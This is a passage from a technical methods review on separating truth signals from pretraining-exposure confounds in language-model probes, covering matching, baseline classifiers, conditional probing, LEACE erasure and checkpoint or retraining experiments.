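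Two other studies tested whether popularity explains errors and found that it didn't. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) examined hallucinations that stay consistent when the model answers repeatedly, which makes them hard to detect. On PopQA, the subject's popularity predicted this consistency with an AUC of 0.41, a weak relation in the opposite direction from the one tested. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists and scored each one's fame from page length, page views and external links. The models were wrong less often when the incorrect scientist was the more famous one. Both results concern the fame of single entities, so pair exposure could still contribute to errors. They suggest checking the direction of the relation between exposure and errors in a dataset before assuming that exposure inflates the probe's score.

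### Splitting by entity

If the same person appears in both the probe's training and test data, the probe can learn that person's usual label. When labels record whether the model answered correctly, famous people are mostly labeled "correct", so a probe that memorizes people's labels is in effect memorizing how much exposure the model had to them.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) compared two ways of splitting ScientistQA, which has several questions about each scientist. A small neural network read the hidden states of a Llama model to predict whether its answers were right. Its AUC was 0.904 when the questions were split at random, but only 0.765 when all questions about the same scientist were kept together (the paper also reports 0.730). The random split also used single held-out sets rather than five-fold cross-validation, so having the same scientists in the training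 and test data may not explain the whole gap.

Overlap can also push a result below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset that stores each example twice, with opposite labels. A random split often put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244. Keeping both copies in the same set raised it to 0.56. A truth dataset with one true and one false statement per subject has the same structure, so both statements belong in the same set.

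Holding out objects as well as subjects discards more data. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) divides the words themselves into training and test words and drops every pair that mixes the two. If a researcher holds out 20% of subjects and 20% of objects at random, 64% of pairs remain for training, 4% remain for testing, and 32% are lost. For statements that pair cities with countries, a researcher loses fewer pairs by holding out whole countries with all their cities, then creating the false statements after the split, drawing each false country from the same side of the split as the city.

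Holding out a whole relation or task is the hardest test. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on the benchmark TruthfulQA. The probe was 82.3% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged only 54.4% on eight other datasets. Probes trained on more than 40 datasets reached about 70% on new tasks. The first probe had evidently learned something specific to TruthfulQA, though these results don't show what.

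None of these splits controls for exposure. A probe that detects familiarity will also detect it for famous people outside the probe's training set, so it can pass a test on new entities without detecting truth. A study therefore needs both entity splits and matching.

### Balancing the training set as well

A test set matched for exposure shows whether a given probe relies on exposure. A probe trained on unbalanced data has already learned this shortcut, so testing it on matched statements doesn't show what a probe trained on balanced data would have found.

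Suppose the hidden states contain a truth signal that gives an AUC of 0.76 on its own, plus a clear familiarity signal, and that 80% of true and 20% of false statements are familiar. The best linear probe for these data uses both signals and has an AUC of 0.89. On a test set where half of each class is familiar, the same probe scores only 0.66, because its reliance on familiarity now adds noise. A probe trained on balanced data scores 0.76, so balancing only the test set would underestimate the truth signal. Measuring the first probe's AUC separately among familiar and unfamiliar statements also gives 0.76 here, but in real data familiarity would still vary somewhat within each group, so this would only partly correct the underestimate.

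When there are too few statements to balance the training set, a control probe can measure how much the bins alone contribute to the original probe's AUC. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the labels among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, trains a second probe on the shuffled labels, and subtracts its AUC from the original probe's. If the labels are shuffled within exposure bins instead, the control probe can learn only which bins contain more true statements. In the worked example, it could reach an AUC of 0.80, higher than the original probe's 0.74.

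### What matching costs

Matching on an inaccurate proxy still leaves residual confounding. Suppose true statements typically have ten times the exposure of false ones, and that within each class a quarter of the variance in log page views reflects exposure. A false statement with as many page views as a typical true one probably has an unusually high count for its class, so its actual exposure is closer to the average for false statements, an example of regression to the mean. After perfect matching on page views, three-quarters of the difference in log exposure remains, so the true statements still have about 5.6 times the exposure of the false ones. A balance table for page views would show no imbalance. Detecting the remaining difference requires a second measure that wasn't used in the matching, such as corpus counts for 100 of the matched pairs.

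A smaller training set can also lower the AUC by itself. Wu and Wei fitted an equation for how probe error falls with the number of labels. For their probe of all layers on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the equation implies an AUC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.60 with 400. A researcher whose matching cut 1,000 statements to 400 could easily mistake that drop for an effect of exposure. Training the same probe on 400 statements drawn at random from the unmatched data shows how much of the drop comes from the smaller training set. Probes with fewer weights need fewer labels, so a probe of a single layer suits a small matched set better than a probe of all layers.

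The matched set also covers different facts from the original. Matching on pair exposure keeps obscure true facts and unusually common false pairs, and drops most of the facts the model knows best. An AUC of 0.6 on such a set may be correct for little-known towns but give no information about capitals. Listing the dropped statements by relation and exposure shows what changed.

When statements are binned by exposure, a researcher can weight the bins to choose which population the average describes. *Beyond Questions* sampled 200 entities from each of its three popularity groups, although the top group holds only 5% of all entities. DeepSeek V3.2's recall in the three groups was 0.354, 0.368 and 0.472. The unweighted average is 0.40, but the average weighted by the groups' actual sizes is 0.36. A probe's AUC can differ much more between groups, so a study should report each group's result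 along with the weights.

The lowest-exposure bin needs separate treatment. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe with two labels must classify every statement as true or false, even one about an entity absent from the training data. An AUC near 0.5 in that bin may mean only that the model never learned the facts. If the AUC is also near 0.5 among well-known facts with balanced exposure, the probe is more likely the problem.

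## Adjusting by baseline, regression and erasure

Matching discards every statement that has no counterpart of similar exposure. To keep all their statements, researchers can instead compare the probe with a classifier that uses only exposure, add the probe's score to a regression on exposure, give the exposure counts to the probe as extra inputs, or erase exposure from the hidden states before training the probe. In each case, controlling for pair exposure will also remove some of the model's knowledge.

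### The score to beat

An exposure-only classifier uses the logarithms of a statement's subject, object and pair counts to predict whether the statement is true. The researcher trains it on the same statements as the probe and tests both on the same held-out statements. If both reach an AUC of 0.80, the probe's score is no evidence that the hidden states contain any information about truth beyond what the counts provide.

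Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls such a score the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between the two. A probe's normalized score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg used this formula with accuracy and with R², the share of variance explained, but it also works with AUCs. In Cheang and colleagues' study, page views separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.93. With a ceiling of 1, the probe recovers 0.06 / 0.13 = 46% of the headroom. For associated errors, page views scored 0.48 and the probe 0.69, so the probe recovers 40%. The probe adds a similar share in both cases, even though its AUCs are very different.

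A probe that outperforms the baseline doesn't necessarily detect truth, because the hidden states may just measure exposure better than the baseline does. In the constructed case used earlier, the probe detects only exposure and has an AUC of 0.73. A classifier given page views that correlate with exposure at 0.5 would score 0.64, so the probe would appear to detect something besides exposure. A classifier given the exact counts would score 0.79, higher than the probe.

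The result also depends on what information the baseline uses. In Garg's test of a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello, a linear probe predicted the color of each square with 74% accuracy. A baseline that used only the square's position and the move number scored 62%. Adding information about the last four moves raised this to 66%, and adding which player had placed each disc raised it to 80%, above the probe. Garg recommends reporting a series of baselines, each adding information to the one before, and choosing them before looking at the probe's scores. For a truth probe, the series could start with the subject count, then add the object count, then the pair count.

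### A baseline of wording

Garg also computed floors for Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets, using only the words and short character sequences in each statement. Most floors were near chance. The exceptions included comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", where the floor was an accuracy of 0.99, and the same comparisons with "smaller", where it was 0.97. A classifier can learn that a statement beginning with a high number and "is larger than" is usually true.

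Wording patterns learned from number comparisons should not help classify statements such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'giraffe'" as true or false. Garg's wording classifier, trained on both sets of comparisons, scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations. Marks and Tegmark's published probes, trained on the same comparisons, scored 0.97, which closes 94% of the gap between the wording classifier's score and a perfect score.

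This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on wording, but the floor doesn't account for exposure. The wording classifier cannot learn that "nariz" appears with "nose" far more often than with "giraffe" in the pretraining data. To rule out exposure as an explanation, a researcher would have to count those pairs and train a second baseline on the counts.

The training data are somewhat reassuring. The set of "larger than" comparisons has 1,980 statements, exactly the number of ordered pairs that 45 numbers can form. If it contains every such pair, as its size suggests, any two numbers appear together in one true statement and one false one, so a probe can't learn from this set to label statements true because their numbers often occur together. The probe could still have learned to detect predictable text. For the translations, a statement's truth correlates at 0.95 with its log-probability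 in LLaMA-2-70B.

### A probe trained on likely text

Marks and Tegmark tested that explanation. They took 10,000 nonfactual texts and ended each with either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token, according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained to tell the two groups apart can learn likelihood, but its labels contain no information about factual truth. They then used this probe to classify true and false statements.

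The probe for likely text performed poorly overall. It was accurate on the translations, where likely statements are usually true, but worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements are usually false, such as those with "not" inserted. Detecting likely text therefore doesn't fully explain how well truth probes transfer across datasets.

Interventions gave a less clear result. Marks and Tegmark took the difference between the two classes' average hidden states and added it to the hidden states of false translation statements. They measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE", where 0 means no change and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. They also subtracted the difference from the hidden states of true statements to move answers the other way.

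| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| City statements | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The likelihood direction had a large effect, and in the 70B model it made false statements look true more effectively than the direction from city statements did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because likelihood and truth are closely correlated in the translations, but they leave the question open. If they are right, an intervention on these statements can't show which of the two a direction encodes. The negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would make a better test.

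A researcher could build a similar comparison for exposure by training a probe to separate frequent from rare names and using it to classify truth. Results from Brzezinka and from Zhong and colleagues suggest that such a probe would be easy to train. The researcher should train it on names alone, since a probe for frequent pairs could detect the model's knowledge of the facts.

### Adding the probe's score to a regression

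A baseline comparison treats the probe and exposure as rivals. A regression can show whether the probe adds anything once exposure is already in the model. The researcher fits two logistic regressions, one with exposure alone and one that also includes the probe's score S:

log odds of truth = f(subject) + g(object) + k(pair) + βS.

Here f, g and k are curves fitted to the log counts. The procedure has four steps:

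1. Divide the statements into folds, keeping all statements about a subject together.
2. Score each fold with a probe trained on the others.
3. Fit both regressions on some of the scored statements.
4. Compare their predictions on the rest.

The second step is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training labels almost perfectly, so in a regression on the same statements its score would seem to explain almost all of the variation in those labels.

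The drop in log loss is a good measure of the gain. Log loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label. Suppose that half the statements are true, and that 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones are familiar. A probe gives a yes-or-no answer that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the statement is familiar. With no inputs, the log loss is 1 bit. Using familiarity as an input lowers it to 0.72 bits, and adding the probe's answer lowers it to 0.54, a gain of 0.18 bits. A probe that detected only familiarity would not lower the loss any further.

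The shape of the curve used to adjust for exposure matters even when the counts are exact. Suppose log exposure is spread evenly over its range and a model represents statements as familiar only above the midpoint. Suppose also that 80% of familiar statements are true, but only 20% of unfamiliar ones. A probe that detects only familiarity then has a correlation of 0.60 with truth. Adjusting for log exposure with a straight line leaves a partial correlation of 0.35, because a line can't fit the sudden step at the midpoint. A spline, which joins several short curves smoothly at chosen points, can fit it much more closely. Counts of zero may need their own term, since they often mean something different from other counts.

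The confidence interval has to allow for related statements. Two statements about Lyon share a name, and all statements from one relation share a template, so their errors tend to be similar. With m statements per group and a correlation of ρ between errors in the same group, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 20 relations with 100 statements each and ρ = 0.05, this factor is 5.95, so the 2,000 statements provide about as much information as 336 independent ones. A researcher can account for this by bootstrapping whole subjects and, separately, whole relations, then reporting the wider interval. With fewer than about 20 relations, that interval may still be unreliable, so it helps to list the gain for each relation.

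### When adjustment raises a correlation

Rohweder and colleagues published an example of regression adjustment. They wanted to predict how faithfully a linear formula reproduces a model's answers for each of 28 relations. For every subject, they used a neutral prompt such as "Miles Davis is known for" to estimate which words the model associates with that subject, then checked how highly the actual answer for the relation ranked among those words. Across relations, this score had a correlation of 0.736 with faithfulness.

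Object cardinality and the general probability of the answer's token might also have explained the correlation. Cardinality, measured as the number of subjects per distinct object, could matter because a relation with few possible answers is easier to get right. The correlation was 0.757 after controlling for cardinality, 0.755 after controlling for token probability, and 0.784 after controlling for both.

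A correlation can rise because a covariate may account for variation in one variable while having little connection with the other. Cardinality had a correlation of 0.355 with faithfulness but only 0.086 with the score. The partial correlation is therefore

(0.736 − 0.355 × 0.086) / √((1 − 0.355²)(1 − 0.086²)) ≈ 0.757.

The adjustment hardly changes the numerator, but it removes some unrelated variation in faithfulness. With only 28 relations, the 95% interval for the original correlation is about 0.5 to 0.87, so the increase to 0.784 is not a clear change.

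This adjustment doesn't control for pretraining exposure. Rohweder and colleagues estimated token frequency from the model by averaging each answer token's log-probability after ten generic openings. They did not adjust for their corpus counts. In the published figures, the object count correlates at 0.57 with faithfulness, so adjusting for it alone could not bring the score's 0.736 correlation with faithfulness below about 0.56, however closely the count tracks the score. Better counts might explain more, and this limit is also subject to sampling error.

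A measurement error had a larger effect than any of these adjustments. In two relations whose answers are years, the tokenizer put a space before the digits, so the first token of every answer was just a space and faithfulness appeared perfect. Uncorrected, the error would have lowered the overall correlation from 0.736 to 0.416.

### Significant is not independent

If a probe's score remains significant after adjusting for exposure, this shows at most that the score contains some information about truth that the measured exposure doesn't. In a dataset of 20,000 statements, a partial correlation of 0.02 would be significant, even though it would explain only 0.04% of the remaining variation.

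A large gain in AUC from adding a probe's score to a regression on exposure doesn't show that the score is independent of exposure either. For example, hidden states might contain two signals. One tracks truth and has an AUC of 0.76. The other is the exact log exposure, which has a correlation of 0.5 with truth and an AUC of 0.79. The best linear probe combines them and reaches 0.86. Adding its score to the regression raises the AUC from 0.79 to 0.86, yet among statements with the same label, the score's correlation with exposure is 0.76.

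To claim that a score is independent of exposure, a study needs to report that last correlation separately for true and false statements. The correlation should be close to zero in both groups and across the whole range of counts.

### Conditional probing

The regression uses a score from a probe that was trained without the exposure counts. That probe may have put most of its weight on familiarity and little on a weaker truth signal. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline to the probe during training. If B is the baseline and H is the hidden state, the measure is

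performance of [B; H] − performance of [B; 0],

where the brackets mean that the two lists of numbers are joined end to end. The zeros only keep the inputs the same length, and a probe trained on B alone works as well. For a truth probe, B would hold the spline terms for the log counts. The researcher trains one probe on the counts and another on the counts plus the hidden state, then subtracts their held-out scores.

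Comparing separate probes on B and H can hide what the hidden state adds. In the example with two signals, suppose another layer contains only the truth signal. A probe on that layer has an AUC of 0.76, below the 0.79 for exposure alone, so the layer appears to add nothing. But a probe given both reaches 0.86, a gain of 0.07 over exposure alone.

Hewitt and colleagues found a similar effect when they probed for parts of speech in the language model ELMo. Their baseline was the model's input layer, which represents each word without its context. Subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer above it and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline from the first layer to the second came from losing information that was already available in the input.

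The gain in bits estimates a quantity called conditional V-information, where V is the set of classifiers allowed, such as all linear ones:

I(H → T | B) = loss from B − loss from B and H.

Each loss is the lowest that any classifier in V can achieve, so the result depends on the type of probe. The gain may be zero with a linear probe but large with a neural network, which would mean that the information is present but not in a linear form.

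The training method also matters with 4,096 activations and about a dozen exposure terms. Most probes use a penalty that keeps weights small, which can stop the larger probe from making full use of the counts. Leaving the exposure weights unpenalized solves this. If the larger probe does worse than the smaller one on held-out statements, it has probably overfitted, and more data or fewer dimensions would help.

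*Confounds in neuroimaging* warns against adding confounders as inputs to a decoder, because they contain information that the researcher doesn't want the prediction to use. The warning holds for the combined probe's own score, because only the difference between that score and the baseline probe's shows whether the hidden state is useful. The difference also depends on how much room for improvement the baseline leaves. A gain of 0.05 is half the possible improvement over a baseline of 0.90 but only an eighth of it over a baseline of 0.60, so gains from datasets with different baselines are hard to compare directly.

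Like the comparison with an exposure-only classifier, conditional probing doesn't correct for an inaccurate proxy.

### Erasing exposure from the hidden states

Instead of supplying the probe with exposure, a researcher can remove it from the hidden states. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for doing this with the smallest possible change, measured by mean squared distance. For a hidden state x with mean μ, the erased state is

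x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

W whitens the data, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part along the directions correlated with exposure. W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and subtracting the result removes that part from x.

When the data already vary equally in every direction, whitening changes nothing. Suppose a two-dimensional hidden state is (2, 1) after subtracting the mean, and exposure lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The state's component in that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the exposure direction.

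*LEACE* proves that if every class has the same average hidden state, no linear classifier can do better, under any convex loss, than predicting the same probabilities for every input. If exposure is divided into rare and common, erasure makes the two averages equal by removing one direction. If exposure is a numerical count, erasure makes its covariance with every activation zero, so no linear regression on the erased states can predict the count. Erasing the subject, object and pair counts together removes up to three directions.

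The researcher then trains a new truth probe on the erased states. If the new probe keeps most of the original probe's AUC, the original probably had a truth signal that doesn't depend on the erased exposure directions.

Erasure handles an inaccurate proxy better than regression does. Regression, a common alternative, predicts each activation from the confounders and keeps the residual. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* does this with eight variables and recordings of brain activity. If page views have a correlation of 0.5 with exposure, regression removes only a quarter of exposure's linear contribution to each activation. LEACE can remove all of it, because its projection depends only on the direction of the covariance between page views and the activations. Random error in page views halves their covariance with every activation, which leaves that direction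 unchanged. However, estimating the direction equally well takes about four times as many statements as an exact measure of exposure would.

This works only if the proxy's errors are unrelated to the hidden states. Page views probably overstate the exposure of celebrities relative to villages, and hidden states surely encode whether a name belongs to a celebrity. The estimated direction will then include some of the difference between celebrities and villages.

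### What linear erasure leaves behind

Removing a linear relation between exposure and the activations doesn't remove a curved one. An activation might be high for both very rare and very common names and low for those in between, and so have no overall correlation with log exposure. Dividing exposure into five bins and erasing the differences among the bins' average activations would remove this pattern by removing up to four directions from the activations.

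Other traces don't appear in the averages. Cheang and colleagues found that name vectors were about 5% shorter in unassociated errors than in correct answers. Length is a nonlinear function of the activations, so it can differ even when the average vectors are identical. A linear probe can't measure length directly, but a neural network can. Researchers who use a nonlinear truth probe should therefore also train a nonlinear probe for exposure on the erased states.

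The check that erasure worked has to use held-out data. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that an optimally fitted logistic probe for the erased attribute has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. This follows from the method and doesn't show whether the erasure holds on new data. When there are fewer statements than activation dimensions, the estimated directions may fit new statements badly, so it is safer to compress the hidden states first, as Zhong and colleagues did.

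### Erasing truth by accident

When truth and exposure are correlated, erasure can also remove part of the truth signal. In the example with two signals, the truth signal is unrelated to exposure once the label is known. The truth signal alone has an AUC of 0.76, but after LEACE the best linear probe reaches only 0.70. If the correlation between truth and exposure were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the best probe would reach 0.60. A researcher could easily mistake this loss for evidence that the probe had depended on exposure.

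He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. The reason follows from splitting the covariance between hidden states and exposure into two parts, where q is the share of true statements:

total covariance = average covariance within labels + q(1 − q) × (difference in mean hidden state) × (difference in mean exposure).

LEACE sets the total covariance between hidden states and exposure to zero. This total is the sum of the average covariance within each label and a part due to differences in average hidden state and average exposure between true and false statements. If both averages still differ after erasure, the second part isn't zero, so the first must cancel it, and exposure remains linearly readable among statements with the same label. The only other way to reach zero is to remove the linear truth signal entirely.

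He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, a variant that removes differences in exposure within each label. In the example with two signals, it would delete the exposure signal and leave the truth signal at 0.76. If the hidden states contained only exposure, a truth probe would fall to 0.50. The method needs truth labels to fit the transformation but not to apply it to new statements.

TC-LEACE was tested on images, so its value for language models is unproven. Across four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, erased attributes remained detectable among images with the same label after LEACE. In chest X-rays, the label was whether the patient had a collapsed lung, and the erased attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear probes had lost after LEACE, while keeping the remaining information about the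 tube within a margin set in advance.

Their analysis also shows why an exposure probe should be tested separately on true and false statements. If 80% of familiar statements and 30% of unfamiliar ones are true, truth alone predicts familiarity with an AUC of 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.75. A probe could therefore still predict exposure with an AUC of 0.75 if the states encode only truth after erasure, but its AUC should be 0.50 among true statements alone or false statements alone.

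Even TC-LEACE can't separate truth from exposure if the model encodes both in the same direction. This is a real possibility for pair exposure, because the model learned many of its facts through it.

### Fitting the adjustment inside the folds

If a researcher adjusts the hidden states using the whole dataset before cross-validating the probe, the held-out statements affect the training data. This can push the probe below chance.

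Suppose that erasure on the full dataset makes the average activations of rare and common statements exactly equal, and that every fold has the same mix of the two. If an activation happens to average 0.1 higher for common statements than for rare ones in the four-fifths of the data used for training, it must average 0.4 lower for common statements in the remaining fifth, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0. When common statements are mostly true, the probe learns to treat higher values of that activation as a sign of truth, but the pattern is reversed in the held-out fold. This can happen with any of thousands of activations.

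The remedy comes from brain imaging, where Snoek, Miletić and Scholte proposed in 2019 that researchers refit the adjustment in every training fold and apply it unchanged to the held-out fold. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* compared the two approaches by predicting people's sex from brain scans while controlling for brain size and age. Both removed the linear effects of the confounders, but adjusting within folds gave a better estimate of performance on new data. In a more recent brain-scan study, *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, the researchers also standardized the confounders using only training data. The same rule applies to placing spline knots, compressing hidden states and finding the directions that LEACE removes.

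### Choosing and reporting an analysis

| Question | Analysis | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Could exposure alone achieve the probe's score? | Exposure-only classifier | Both AUCs on the same held-out statements |
| Does this probe's score add to measured exposure? | Regression with and without the score | Drop in held-out log loss, with an interval clustered by subject and relation |
| Do the hidden states add to measured exposure? | Conditional probing | Difference between the two probes' held-out scores |
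| Can a probe find truth without the linear exposure directions? | Erasure, then a new probe | AUC before and after, and how well exposure can still be predicted within each label |

Most studies can run the first two analyses from saved scores and counts, without the hidden states. Conditional probing is better for claims about what a model represents, while regression is better for claims about one finished probe. Erasure is most useful when the proxy is noisy but unbiased, provided the study reports both LEACE and the version that works within labels.

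Disagreement between the analyses can be informative, as when conditional probing shows a clear gain but the probe's accuracy falls to chance after LEACE. If accuracy recovers when the researcher erases exposure only within labels, LEACE had probably removed truth information along with exposure. If accuracy stays at chance, either the hidden states reflected familiarity better than the counts did, or the model encodes truth and exposure in the same direction.

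For every result, a study should report the exposure measure, an estimate of its accuracy, and the numbers of subjects, relations and statements. It should also report the correlation between the probe's score and log exposure within each label, because a probe can pass all four analyses and still give higher scores to familiar statements.

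## Varying exposure directly

Adjusting for exposure sometimes leaves the question open, as when controlling for pair exposure lowers a probe's AUC from 0.90 to 0.60. A researcher can then vary the exposure and measure how the probe's scores change.

False statements are better than true ones for testing whether a probe detects truth or familiarity. Extra text about Lyon and France usually teaches the model the fact too, so it should raise the true statement's score with either kind of probe. But extra text that mentions Sydney and Australia together should raise a familiarity probe's score for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", but should raise a truth probe's score only if it misleads the model about the capital. A study that varies exposure therefore needs to report results for true and false statements separately.

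### Training checkpoints

The design that takes the least compute uses published OLMo and Pythia checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. A researcher can count how often each pair has occurred up to each checkpoint, fit a probe there, and test whether a statement's score follows its count, all without training a new model. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted entities this way for four OLMo 2 models with 26 checkpoints each. They adapted batch search and summed the counts for each entity's aliases, but they studied the models' answers rather than a probe.

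Models improve at almost everything during training, and this general improvement is a new confounder when comparing checkpoints. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B prompts that began with true or false statements, and trained a linear classifier at each checkpoint to tell the two kinds apart. Its AUC was 0.59 after 3,000 training steps (updates of the model's weights), 0.75 after 20,000 and 0.83 at the end, after 143,000. Over the same period, a typical fact's count would have grown about 48-fold. General improvement therefore makes scores and counts rise together even if exposure to a particular fact has no effect on its score.

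Facts whose counts stay flat between two checkpoints can serve as a control, because their scores change without new exposure. Suppose that, as the model improves, the scores of false statements fall by an average of 0.22 for pairs whose counts stayed flat, but by only 0.14 for pairs whose counts grew. Exposure may explain the 0.08 difference.

Flat counts are hard to find, however. If a pair occurs five times in a randomly ordered corpus, the chance that all five fall in the first half is 1 in 32. Nearly all flat-count facts are therefore rare ones on which the model scores poorly, so it makes sense to compare them only with facts that had similar counts and scores at the earlier checkpoint. Scores on flat-count facts may also fall because of forgetting. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found that the probability a model assigns to a batch of text rises sharply just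 after training on it, but much of that gain then disappears.

A regression can use all the facts at once by giving each fact and each checkpoint its own constant:

score = fact constant + checkpoint constant + c × log(1 + count).

The checkpoint constants absorb general improvement, and c measures the effect of exposure. But in a shuffled corpus, the constants also absorb most of the growth in exposure. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000, a common pair might go from 10,000 occurrences to 20,000 and a rarer one from 100 to 200. The natural logarithm of each count rises by the same 0.7, so this growth can't be used to estimate c. The useful variation comes from very rare facts and from changes in the training mixture, such as the annealing stage, when some facts suddenly become more common.

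### Two models with different corpora

A researcher can avoid the problem of time by comparing two finished models, using the same-sentence design that Nik Khah applied to loss. The researcher regresses the difference in a statement's probe score between the two models on the difference in its pair's log count between their corpora. A positive slope among false statements would suggest that the probes respond to familiarity.

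The two probes' scores need a common scale. If one probe produces log odds from −10 to 10 and the other from −2 to 2, the difference between them will mostly reflect the first probe's score. A researcher can run both probes on the same reference statements, then standardize each probe's scores using its mean and standard deviation among statements with the same label. One model may still separate true from false better than the other, which is another reason to fit the two labels separately.

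This design can detect less when the corpora are similar. Kandpal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.95 between pair counts in the Pile and C4. If log counts correlate that strongly and have a standard deviation of 2.5 in each corpus, the standard deviation of their difference is only 2.5 × √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.8. A typical pair's exposure then differs between the corpora by about a factor of two.

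Independent counting errors would account for differences of that size if they made up 5% of the variance in each set of log counts. Nik Khah's weak results for exact sentences came from counts that agreed much less. A probe study would do better to find pairs that one corpus covers far more heavily and check their counts by hand, because selecting the largest differences also selects the largest errors.

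### Retraining on altered text

Researchers can make stronger causal claims if they control the training text. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. Before training the second, they sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of pair counts (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document that contained both entities of a sampled question. This removed about 30% of the corpus. Both models did poorly on questions that originally had few such documents, but the second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many.

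The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by analyzing only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would affect those questions too. They could have corrected for it better by subtracting the change on questions whose documents remained. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain the large drop on common facts.

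For a truth probe, deletion has another drawback, because it removes the model's knowledge of the fact along with the exposure.

Cost is the main obstacle to retraining, and Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced it by combining ten experiments in a single pretraining run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the text. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments did little harm to the model's general ability. On 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions, the altered 1B model scored 55.15% and the original scored 55.51%.

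One experiment taught the model facts about invented entities. Every 1,000 steps, a control program measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they would appear in later training text. By the end, the probability was 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

This method is useful for estimating how much exposure a model needs to learn something, but it would be a poor way to set exposure in a probe study because the frequency depends on how well the model is learning. If the program adjusted each fact's frequency separately, the hardest facts would receive the most exposure, and a researcher might conclude that exposure lowers a probe's score. Assigning fixed frequencies to facts at random avoids this.

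Experiments that share a training run may also interfere with one another. To test for this beforehand, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained an existing checkpoint on text in which about 1% came from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the others, repeating this for each experiment. They checked the method on benchmarks known to be related, where training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a science test, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference among their ten experiments, though the test did not suit the one on verbatim memorization. They advise caution when two experiments target similar behavior, as two that use invented facts might.

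### Frequency as a shortcut to the right answer

Chan and colleagues changed the frequencies of real entities and asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Across 215 countries and territories in the corpus of OLMo 2 13B, the logarithms of frequency and area have a correlation of 0.62. If these logarithms were jointly normal, a model without any information about area could choose the more frequent country and be right about 71% of the time. France and Brazil are an exception, because France appears 211.5 million times in the corpus and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil has about 15 times the area.

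To find out what determined a model's choices, they fitted a logistic regression with three inputs: the ratio of the two entities' counts so far, the order of the names in the question, and the ratio of the true values. They then removed each input in turn and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's answers.

Models with 163 million parameters relied mostly on frequency at first, but its influence peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000. They then favored whichever country was named first or last, and models that saw enough worked comparisons eventually used the true values. Chan and colleagues then selected training text in which countries appeared about equally often. This made the early reliance on frequency much weaker, and balancing the worked comparisons too nearly eliminated it. Models trained on ordinary text kept some of the bias late in training and were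 still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

The larger OLMo 2 models followed a similar order. At the earliest checkpoint of the 32B model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 tasks. These included eight of the nine tasks in which the model had to choose the smaller value, where the more frequent entity is usually wrong. Researchers could easily add this check to a probing study by reversing a question so that the more frequent entity is the wrong answer.

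Balancing the countries also changed the subject matter of the training text, for example by removing passages about American politics. Chan and colleagues did not control for this change, and they leave open whether hidden states track entity frequency during training. Their results still suggest that a probe's dependence on exposure could change with training, so evidence from an early checkpoint may not apply to the finished model.

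### A crossed-frequency test

The most decisive test for a truth probe would use invented facts, so that the researcher controls every occurrence. Suppose the training text places the invented town of Dovrel in the province of Teskia. Other passages mention Dovrel with another province, Varnow, without placing it there, as in "The ferry from Dovrel to Varnow runs daily". According to the text, "Dovrel is in Teskia" is then true and "Dovrel is in Varnow" is false, however often each pair appears.

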